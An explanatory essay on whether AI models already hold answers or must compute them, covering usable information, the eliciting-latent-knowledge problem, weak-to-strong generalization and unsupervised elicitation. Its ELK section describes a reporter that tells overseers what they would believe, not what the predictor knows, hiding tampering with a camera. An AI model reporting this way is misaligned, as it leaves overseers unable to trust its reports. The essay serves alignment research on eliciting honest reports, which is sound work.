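# Stored knowledge and answers computed at inference time: what can be elicited from superhuman models

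## What it means for a model to have an answer already

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, get their answers in two ways. Sometimes training has stored the answer in the network, and it is available as soon as the network has processed the question. At other times the network has to work the answer out while someone is using it, by writing pages of reasoning or searching through possibilities. Engineers call this period of use *inference time*, as opposed to training time, so the second kind of answer is computed at inference time.

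The distinction between stored knowledge and answers computed at inference time matters because people want reliable judgments from models that exceed them, including on matters they cannot check themselves. Much of the research on this problem relies on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to report or use what it already has rather than teaching it something new. Elicitation is also the usual explanation for weak-to-strong experiments, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's error-prone labels. That explanation depends on the word "already", which is ambiguous. Distinguishing its meanings requires a few facts about how these models run.

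### Weights, activations and passes

A language model is a neural network, which for present purposes is a long arithmetic procedure with billions of adjustable constants called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model processes. The *activations*, also called hidden states, are the values the network computes internally while processing a text, so they change from one text to the next.

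The network receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them using its own weights. One run through the stack is a *forward pass*. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a pass can take, so a hard question gets no more steps per pass than an easy one.

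A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Each token of that reasoning becomes input for later passes, and the total number of steps grows with the length of the text. The written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Developers usually do this training with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A *direct answer* is one the model gives with no written reasoning.

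Activations are numbers, so a researcher can record them and look for an answer there without relying on what the model writes. The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the text. To build a probe for truth, a researcher feeds the model a few thousand statements, half of them true, and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then trains the classifier on these recordings and tests it on new statements. Many probes just compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Researchers keep them this simple because a powerful classifier might solve the problem by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

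### Three kinds of answer

An answer is *represented* if a simple reader, such as a probe, can recover it from the activations that the question alone produces. It is *recallable* if the weights hold it but only some prompts bring it into the activations. It is *derivable* if the model reaches it only through further steps of reasoning or search. Represented and recallable answers are *stored*, and derivable answers are *computed*. Four questions illustrate how the terms apply and where they fit poorly, but they are not test results.

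Once a strong model has read "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" is presumably already in its activations, and a direct answer suffices. Obscure capitals may be different. The capital of Palau is Ngerulmud, but its largest town and former capital is Koror. A model might well answer Koror to the plain question and Ngerulmud when the prompt first lists other Pacific states with their seats of government. The added list contains no information about Palau, so the correct answer came from the model's weights, which makes it recallable.

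The product 17 × 24 is a less clear-cut case. A person can split the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add to get 408. A model may have memorised the product in training, or it may carry out some version of the calculation in its layers between reading the question and producing the first token. Either way, a probe could find 408 in the activations, so the answer is represented, although it was stored in the everyday sense only if the model memorised it. The definition deliberately covers both cases because a person who wants to read out the answer has the same task in each. Experiments are needed to determine how much calculation fits into a single pass. When the calculation does not fit, the model has to write down the partial products, and the answer is derivable rather than represented.

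Whether a chess network already has the best move stored or has to compute it depends on the position. In a quiet position, a network trained on many games may favour the right move without searching. In a sharp one, the right move can look like a blunder until someone follows the replies eight moves deep, so a network that doesn't search will probably miss a move that a search would find. A further complication is that the rules and the position determine which moves are best under perfect play, whether or not any player or program could ever work them out.

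The prime factors of a 300-digit number are an extreme example of this last point. Suppose the number, N, is the product of two 150-digit primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. Finding them by trial division means trying about 10^150 candidates, which would take about 10^132 seconds at a billion billion candidates a second. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Much better methods exist, but no published method makes the general problem easy on ordinary computers. So a present-day model could derive the factors in principle but not in practice. If N and its factors appeared together in the training text, however, the model could answer by recalling them. Whether a model can recall an answer or would have to derive it therefore depends on both the question and the model.

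Philosophers of mind had drawn similar distinctions for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is *occurrent* in the rare moments when it crosses his mind and *dispositional* the rest of the time, which is close to the relation between a represented answer and a recallable one. Robert Audi's "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994) further distinguishes having a belief from being ready to form one. Someone who has never considered a proposition may be ready to believe it as soon as it comes up, but does not believe it yet. Other philosophers count more as belief. On one proposal in the same encyclopedia entry, someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes *implicitly* that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, because these propositions follow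 swiftly from what the person explicitly believes. Swiftness comes in degrees, so the proposal gives no sharp line between implicit belief and derivability. Earlier logics of belief had the awkward consequence that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) offered an alternative that he considered more workable computationally. An Oxford web page, *Levesque – belief and awareness*, says his logic has two operators, one for a relatively small set of explicit beliefs and one for an infinite set of implicit beliefs that includes all their logical consequences. Under the second operator, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic and has seen N already implicitly believes what its prime factors are.

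### Usable information

That conclusion is logically sound but useless to anyone who wants the factors. Claude Shannon's theory of information has the same limitation, because its measure of how much one variable reveals about another, *mutual information*, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The mutual information between the messages and the enemy's plans is high, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet an analyst without the key learns nothing. The paper therefore includes the reader's computational limits in its definition of information.

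Call the thing to be predicted Y and the evidence X. A *predictive family*, written 𝒱, is the set of prediction methods the reader is able to use. Each method f takes a piece of evidence x, or no evidence at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for each possible answer y; the notation for that probability is f[x](y). The penalty for a prediction is −log f[x](y). It is zero if the method gave the true answer a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the smallest average penalty that any method in the family can achieve:

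$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E_{y}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]$$

Predictive 𝒱-information, or usable information, is the amount by which the evidence lowers that uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

For example, let Y be whether a statement is true, with half of the statements true, and let X be a model's activations. Without the activations, the best prediction is 50 per cent, and the uncertainty is one bit. Suppose the best probe in the family is right nine times in ten and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 90 per cent. The remaining uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, so the activations hold about 0.53 bits of usable information for this family of probes. Xu and colleagues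 also require *optional ignorance*, which means that the reader must be able to ignore the evidence and still make any prediction it could have made using it. This guarantees that usable information is never negative.

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals the variance explained by a linear regression (R² times the total variance). A linear probe is restricted in nearly the same way.

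In the factoring question, let N be the product of two random 150-digit primes and Y the smaller prime. There are about 2.6 × 10^147 such primes, so identifying one takes roughly 490 bits. N determines Y, so the mutual information between them is also roughly 490 bits, and a reader with unlimited computation can extract all of it. A reader limited to feasible computation can still learn that Y is no larger than the square root of N, for example, but that is worth a few bits at most. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, such a reader cannot extract the rest.

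Usable information also depends on direction, whereas Shannon's mutual information is the same both ways. Xu and colleagues point to *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers assume, infeasible to reverse. For a reader limited to polynomial time (time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem), the input of such a function carries far more usable information about the output than the output does about the input. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing their product N is trivial, but recovering the primes from N is the 300-digit problem.

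The consequence that matters most for language models is that computation can create usable information. A classical theorem, the *data processing inequality*, rules this out for Shannon's measure: whatever function t one applies to X, the result t(X) has no more mutual information with Y than X had. Xu and colleagues use RSA encryption to show why the theorem misleads here. With the public key known, plaintext and ciphertext determine each other, so their mutual information with any label is identical. But a person or a language-processing program can predict the label, say the topic of the message, from the plaintext and hardly at all from the ciphertext. With t as decryption and 𝒱 as a class of such programs,

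$$I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)\;>\;I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)\approx 0$$

A forward pass is a t of this kind, and so is a chain of thought. Neither adds any fact that the weights and the question did not already determine. Random choices among tokens add only noise, which does not help in itself. Both processes change the form of the information so that a weak reader can use it.

For a fixed family 𝒱 of simple probes, the three kinds of answer differ in where usable information first appears. An answer is represented if the activations from the plain question hold plenty of usable information about it. It is recallable if those activations hold little, but the activations from some other prompt that does not itself give the answer away hold plenty. It is derivable if no such prompt helps and the information appears only after the model has reasoned or searched. This classification depends on the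 choice of 𝒱. If the family is wide enough, every answer that the question determines counts as represented, including the factors of N, because the "probe" would do the factoring. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that a representation that encodes Y in a highly nonlinear form may have high total information about Y but low usable information. An answer can be encoded this way in the activations, and a linear probe will miss it.

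Mutual information is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions, such as activations, but Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from samples with a known margin of error, as long as the family of readers is not too complex. In practice, researchers train the best probe they can and measure its penalty. Usable information is an average over many questions, so it can hide differences between them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version, which compares the reader's prediction for one answer with and without the evidence. Unlike the average, it can be negative, which happens when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the evidence.

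### Eliciting latent knowledge

Usable information measures how well the best reader in a family could do, but it gives no method for finding that reader when nobody can supply the right answers to train it on, as with a model that exceeds its supervisors. Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu (not the Yilun Xu of usable information theory) wrote the best-known statement of this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on making advanced AI safe. The problem is known as ELK.

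In the SmartVault example, cameras and a large array of machinery protect a diamond in a building, and an AI system runs the machinery. The system's central part is a *predictor*, a network that takes in the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera will show afterwards. Humans judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos look good to them. Some of the action sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond after altering the camera so that it still shows a diamond, and the video would look perfect. But the predictor could predict that video only because its internal computation took the tampering into account, and in that sense it "knows" about tampering that the humans would want to be told about. In the abstract of a talk, reproduced by Gerlach in *Eliciting latent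 knowledge*, Christiano gives a simpler case, in which a video model may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame.

To get at such knowledge, Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a *reporter* to the predictor, a second output that draws on the same internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple scenes, where they are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes they cannot follow.

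Two different reporters do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe from the actions and video alone. In simple scenes people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answer. In the tampering case the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Nothing in the training data favours the translator, and if the human labellers make mistakes, the data favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

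Asking the model directly does not avoid the difficulty. As EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out, people often write false things, so the likeliest continuation of a text is not always the true one. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of producing better labels, using expert operators or AI assistants. For each, they construct a reporter that matches the improved labels but still fails on tampering that exploits something the labellers never understood. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem leaves open that such training usually works, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the network. Christiano and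 colleagues had already moved in that direction with penalties on how complex or slow the reporter is, and Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses attempts to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that is known to predict human behaviour. Probes also look inside the network. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) presents ELK as a search for patterns in the activations that point to the truth even where the model's output is misleading, on the assumption that the model is knowledgeable but its behaviour is untrusted.

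Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knowledgeable", but they list signs that together make a strong case that a model knows something. The two that matter here are that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is a cause of the model's success at its own task. The tampered camera qualifies, because the predictor gets the video right by tracking the tampering. A fact that the predictor could have worked out but did not need does not qualify. They say the signs are not necessary conditions, so such a fact may still fall within the problem, but the signs show what kind of case they had in mind.

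Eliciting Latent Knowledge also requires that a solution run in about the same time as the original model and take a similar amount of computation to train. These limits leave room for translating what the predictor has found, but not for a long new investigation. Even translation may take a lot of computation, since a predictor with 10^13 internal variables might force the translator to consult a great many of them for a single answer. The paper considers questions that would take more computation to answer when it discusses penalising slow reporters. It notes that real scenes can contain inference problems of any difficulty, and that an AI system that observes an encrypted text would find it prohibitively hard to work out the plaintext. Such a question "could stump both of them", the direct translator as well as the human simulator.

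Suppose the vault has a keypad, N is printed on the door, and the code is the smaller prime factor of N. The camera records N, so the video contains the code in Shannon's sense, but the predictor cannot extract it and makes its predictions without it. Even an honest reporter asked for the code would have nothing to translate. This is not a failure of elicitation, because the predictor has no knowledge of the code. If the original system is instead a reasoning model that spends an hour on each prediction, the same limit on computation allows the reporter an hour too, and ELK then covers whatever the system worked out and used along the way.

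Friedl and colleagues separate the possible sources of an AI system's advantage more explicitly. The system may observe more than the human, as the astronomer Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope and his colleagues had only calculations. It may also have a better model of the same observations, like a drone that can interpret laser measurements that look like a meaningless cloud of points to its operator. In a footnote, they set aside the case in which the system knows more because it has more computing power. They assume instead that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, which implies that anyone who has seen N knows its factors.

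## How imperfect labels select a concept the strong model already has

The usual explanation of weak-to-strong learning assumes only that a strong model already separates true statements from false ones, or safe code from unsafe code. It does not require agents that reason perfectly. The supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the model's many distinctions the supervisor means. Such labels are a *weak pointer*, a small or error-prone signal that selects a concept the strong model already has. Selecting a concept takes far less information than teaching one, and a short calculation shows how much less.

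### The bit count

Suppose a model's activations divide statements into two equal groups in about a million (2^20) different ways. One of these candidate concepts is truth, and others might be "mentions a place" or "sounds confident". If all the candidates are equally likely beforehand, singling one out takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers can halve the list down to one. A correct label on a random statement rules out about half of the remaining candidates, which provides about one bit. About 20 correct labels are therefore enough to single out truth.

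Now suppose the supervisor labels 30 per cent of the statements wrongly, and the errors fall at random. Each label then carries

$$1-H(0.3)=1+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.7\log_2 0.7\approx 0.12\ \text{bits},$$

where H is Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome. At that rate, 20 bits take about 170 labels. The learner can find the concept by counting agreements. Truth should match about 119 of the 170 labels and a typical rival about 85, although the luckiest of a million rivals will match about 116. So 170 is a bare minimum, at which truth comes out ahead roughly two times in three. With 300 labels it does so well over nine times in ten.

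Teaching the model a concept it lacks takes many more labels than selecting one it already has. If a full description of the concept would take a million bits, the same supervisor has to provide at least 8.4 million labels.

In a real model, some candidates are more likely than others. If a candidate has prior probability p, selecting it takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-a-thousand concept takes about 84 of these noisy labels and a one-in-a-billion concept about 250. A concept's prior probability is one way to understand its *salience*, which is how easily prompting, light training or a simple probe picks it out.

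The calculation fails if the errors are systematic. Suppose the supervisor marks statements as true whenever they sound confident, and this rule agrees with the truth 70 per cent of the time. The labels are as accurate as before, but "sounds confident" is one of the candidate concepts and matches all 170 labels, while truth still matches about 119. Counting agreements therefore selects "sounds confident" instead of truth. The same thing happens if the model has the concept "what this supervisor would say", which is the human simulator of the ELK problem.

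Extra labels then do harm. Describing the labels as truth plus a list of errors takes 0.88 bits per label, whereas describing them as the supervisor's mistaken concept takes none, so each label favours the mistaken concept by 0.88 bits. If that concept starts out 50 bits less salient than truth, it overtakes truth after 57 labels, and the learner would do better to stop before then.

### Small models as supervisors

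The main evidence for the pointer explanation comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that used small models in place of human supervisors. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, meaning they trained it further on a limited set of examples. This model then labelled new questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do, a score called the *strong ceiling*. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the computation used in their original training differed by a factor of up to ten million.

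The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with entirely correct labels.

Students outperformed their supervisors almost everywhere, but by very different margins. On 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, the students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. PGR rose with the size of both models. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best move, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 per cent when the two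 models were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, so a stronger student left more of its ability unused. In *reward modelling*, where a model predicts which of two chatbot responses people will prefer, the students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20.

The bit count suggests that such differences might depend on the kind of errors in the labels, and Burns and colleagues tested this. They trained probes on one model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor probe could read only some of the activations, while the student probe could read all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. The student ended up little better than its supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became substantially more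 accurate than its labels.

In an extreme case with full fine-tuning, they also added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt as an opinion (for instance, "I think this is correct"), which made copying the supervisor trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

In the ordinary experiments, students also copied some errors. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR 15 percentage points above its final value. A real supervisor could not find that moment, because doing so requires correct labels. But the result is consistent with students learning the true concept first, because it is more salient, and then gradually shifting to a mistaken one. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Perhaps a large language model has no readily available concept of the mistakes a small one typically makes. It may well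 have one of human mistakes, since language models learn from human writing, and Burns and colleagues list this as a reason their results could be too optimistic.

One of their remedies, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, gives the student's own opinion more weight. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and theirs has two parts:

$$L(f)=(1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f(x)\big)$$

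Here f(x) is the student's prediction for question x, f_w(x) is the supervisor's label, f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, and CE (cross-entropy) is a penalty for disagreement. The weight α starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. The student therefore first learns from the labels which task it faces, and later training increasingly rewards it for agreeing with its own rounded predictions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. That gain is hard to explain unless the student already had useful knowledge of the tasks. In the test with the supervisor's opinion in the prompt, however, the same method reached an average PGR of only 4.6 per cent.

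No remedy worked on every task. The researchers tried *bootstrapping*, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one, and so on. This helped in chess, but in preliminary tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

### Evidence about salience

If labels work by selecting concepts the strong model already has, researchers should be able to find signs of those concepts before training and strengthen them without teaching the answers. Burns and colleagues looked for evidence of both.

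For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples did about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five yes-or-no labels provide at most five bits of information. Those labels and a one-line description of the task were enough to identify the concept, so the concept must have been very salient to the model.

On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on the strong model's final activations with correct labels averaged 72 per cent accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent. The probe therefore missed something that the network could use after fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the *weak* labels and trained a new probe on the resulting activations, again with correct labels. This probe reached 78 per cent, which closes 60 per cent of the gap, so fine-tuning on error-filled labels had made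 the true concept easier for a linear probe to extract.

The 78 per cent measures what the final probe could read from the activations. A weak supervisor could not achieve that score, because the probe needed correct labels. The fine-tuned student's own answers were noticeably worse, even though its activations contained better ones.

In reward modelling, the researchers first trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations, including the responses that people had ranked worst. This was meant to make the concept more salient without using any preferences. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same initial training. Some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the text may have given the model a little information about quality.

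All these tasks resemble things that people write about, and the models had probably met many of them during their original training. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge "might be more latent" because no such text will exist for it, and that it may then be harder to elicit. They partially check this with DINO, an image model trained without labels, which therefore never saw the names of the categories it later had to recognise. A probe on DINO's activations scored 64.2 per cent when trained on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier that itself scored 56.6. The same probe scored 74.9 with correct labels, so the PGR was about 42 per cent. A weak model's labels can evidently select a concept that training never named. But a network can identify an object in a picture in a single pass, so the experiment does not address answers that take longer to work out.

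### Ceilings with and without written reasoning

PGR uses the strong ceiling to measure what the student could have achieved. Burns and colleagues write that the ceiling should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows", but whether it does depends on how the model was allowed to answer.

Their appendix describes the answer formats, none of which leaves room for a chain of thought. For the language tasks, the researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that has just two outputs, for yes and no, so the student answered each question in one forward pass. In reward modelling, the student gave each response a single score. In chess, it received the moves so far and had to give the next one. The ceiling models answered in the same formats, so the ceiling is the best performance the researchers obtained from direct answers.

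Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent and the student scores 75. Suppose also that, with correct labels, the strong model scores 80 when it answers directly and 95 when it reasons in writing first.

| Ceiling | Gap above the supervisor | Student's gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers: 80 | 20 points | 15 points | 75% |
| Written reasoning: 95 | 35 points | 15 points | 43% |

Both figures are correct. The 75 per cent measures how well the labels brought out what the model could produce at once, which covers represented answers and those recallable answers that fine-tuning makes available. The 43 per cent is measured against a total that also includes answers the model has to derive. Better labels alone will not get this student to 95, since a model that answers directly reaches only 80 even with perfect labels. So a high PGR in the 2023 experiments is evidence about stored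 answers, but not about how well weak labels would work with a model that reasons for pages before it answers.

PGR also has a problem at the lower end, because it compares the student with its supervisor rather than with the strong model before it received the weak labels. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalisation has occurred only if the student also outperforms the strong model without weak supervision. In the example, if the strong model had scored 78 from a plain prompt, the student would have lost three points despite a PGR of 75 per cent. Somerstep and colleagues say that the 2023 study lacks this comparison. Its headline results do, but its appendix includes the comparison for chess. There, some strong students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same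 model without fine-tuning, which supports the objection.

In a related chess experiment, fine-tuning the students on only easy puzzles, with correct labels, improved their average accuracy over all puzzles. But on hard puzzles, rated 2000 or more, they did no better than the original model or slightly worse. The easy examples may have selected the wrong concept, such as moves that win at once. Or the hard puzzles may need more calculation than the network can do before it has to write a move, in which case selecting the right concept would not have helped. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

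### What the theory assumes and proves

Mathematical models of weak-to-strong learning specify exactly what the strong model starts with. Somerstep and colleagues describe the strong model as a mixture of K concepts. Each concept k is a list of numbers β_k that determines how a question turns into an answer, and the model uses it with probability α_k. The goal is for the strong model to use one particular concept, k*, but the supervisor's labels come from a version of k* damaged by either random noise or a consistent bias.

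Their first result concerns ordinary fine-tuning. They treat it as a compromise between fitting the weak labels and staying close to the original model, with a number η for the strength of the pull towards the original. The student's expected error is then at least

$$\Big(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\Big)^2\varepsilon_{\text{weak}}^2+\Big(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\Big)^2\varepsilon_{\text{strong}}^2,$$

where the two ε² terms are the squared biases of the biased supervisor and of the original strong model. A small η lets in the supervisor's bias, a large one keeps the original model's, and no choice removes both.

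Their alternative is to put n of the weakly labelled examples in the prompt, let the unaltered strong model answer the remaining questions afresh, and fine-tune it on these new answers. Under their assumptions, the student's excess error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{m}+\sum_{k\neq k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-n\rho}$$

The first term is the usual estimation error from fitting d numbers to m new answers with noise of variance σ². The second is the weight remaining on the wrong concepts, which shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. The rate ρ is lower for a worse supervisor but stays positive as long as the supervisor's labels are somewhat related to the right concept. Solving for n recovers the bit count. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the wrong concepts' total weight relative to α_{k*}, so excluding a million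 wrong concepts takes only twice as many examples as excluding a thousand, and a salient concept needs fewer examples.

The proof requires all the concepts to be at right angles to one another and the supervisor's bias to have no component along any rival concept. The theorem therefore does not cover a supervisor who consistently follows a mistaken concept that the student also has. With such a supervisor, the examples in the prompt would lead the student to the mistake exponentially fast. The proof also assumes that the model performs ideal statistical inference and treats the examples as independent, which Somerstep and colleagues call a strong assumption.

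Their experiments include a case that fits the assumptions well. Small models answered questions in the voice of a pirate and got many facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, one of them said John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with other such answers in its prompt, also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman. Pirate speech is unrelated to film history, so the errors did not point towards any rival concept. Fine-tuning directly on the small models' answers transmitted the errors along with the style. On mathematics problems, direct fine-tuning often made GPT-3.5 worse, while fine-tuning on the answers produced by prompting improved it. For the stronger GPT-4o-mini, even the prompted answers brought little gain.

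Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student model whose earlier training has located each concept only roughly. Each concept is a direction in the d-dimensional input space, and the earlier training has narrowed the search for it to a subspace of s dimensions. They prove that the student can find the direction from a number of weakly labelled examples that grows as s^{3/2}, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and does not depend on d. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without the subspace would need at least on the order of 10,000.

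This is elicitation in a weaker sense than selecting a concept the student already has, because the student does learn something, although the teacher limits what it can learn. The theorem doesn't guarantee an error below the teacher's, so it explains why a strong student learns efficiently from a good specialist but not why the student would outperform the specialist at its own task. Awano and Suzuki also show that their method preserves the student's other abilities, whereas standard fine-tuning damages those that resemble the target. The networks have two layers, and the supporting experiments use artificial data.

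A student can also surpass its supervisor without elicitation. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this for a student that starts from random weights and so has no concepts to elicit. Their data contain easy signals, such as a dog's face, and hard ones, such as its tail. The teacher is too simple to use the hard signals, so it has to guess when an example contains nothing else. But many examples contain both, and the student can learn about the tail from those the teacher labels correctly using the face. With plenty of data, the student reaches almost perfect accuracy early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. In experiments, training the student until it agreed with all of them removed its advantage. A positive PGR could therefore come from ordinary learning, so the case for elicitation needs more specific evidence, such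 as the five-example prompts.

### Elicitation without labels

The strongest evidence of this kind would be a method that dispenses with the supervisor's labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose one called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels that the model itself finds easy to predict from one another. For a set D of questions x_i with labels y_i, the score is

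$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Each term of the sum measures how confidently the model predicts one label after seeing all the other questions with their labels. A high total suggests that the labels follow a single concept that the model has. α sets the weight of this total, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both being marked correct. Without I(D), the search can end with the same useless label on every question, because identical labels are perfectly predictable.

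ICM cannot try every possible labelling, so it searches step by step. It starts with about eight questions and gives them random labels. Then it repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, repairs any contradictions and checks the score. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

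They tested ICM on three datasets, using Llama 3 models that had not been trained as assistants. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model had to judge whether a worked solution was right. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. For Alpaca, the model had to judge which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

| Task | Plain prompt | Fine-tuned on ICM labels | Fine-tuned on outside labels |
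|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

The models scored at or near chance with a plain prompt, but nearly everything that correct labels could elicit could also be elicited without outside labels. Much of this ability was therefore recallable. Contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that trains a probe without labels, reached only 67, 63 and 53 per cent on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data, so they cannot rule out that it contained some of the test material. They think this is unlikely to explain the results, partly because the plain prompts did so badly.

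The models outperformed humans on one task. They were given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which was the man's. Five human annotators averaged 60 per cent on the test set, while ICM reached about 80 per cent, the same as correct labels. A prompt with human labels did much worse. One reason is that its 48 labels were only 53.8 per cent accurate, so they would have carried about 0.2 bits in total even if their errors had been random.

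Another comparison fits the bit count less well. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until the labels were as inaccurate as ICM's. By the earlier argument, random errors should be harmless, but the models did better with ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. The errors would then be systematic but do little damage, because the concept behind them is nearly right. The number of examples probably matters too. These labels had to fit in a prompt, which for Alpaca meant 160 examples, whereas the probes that overcame random errors in the 2023 study had about 13,000.

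ICM still needs something to indicate which concept to apply, and the task description provides it. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a task they designed to be impossible. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as the better poem. When the model was asked to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. Llama can surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, and a few dozen labels might have been enough to show that this was the criterion. But the words "better poem" don't indicate that criterion, and coherence cannot reveal what a particular person wants.

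The same limitation applies to truth. If a model can predict what most people believe, labels that follow popular belief are just as coherent as labels that follow the facts, and the search may find either. On TruthfulQA it mostly found labels that follow the facts, but the score alone doesn't guarantee this. Wen and colleagues accept that people will still have to check whether a model has understood the task as intended.

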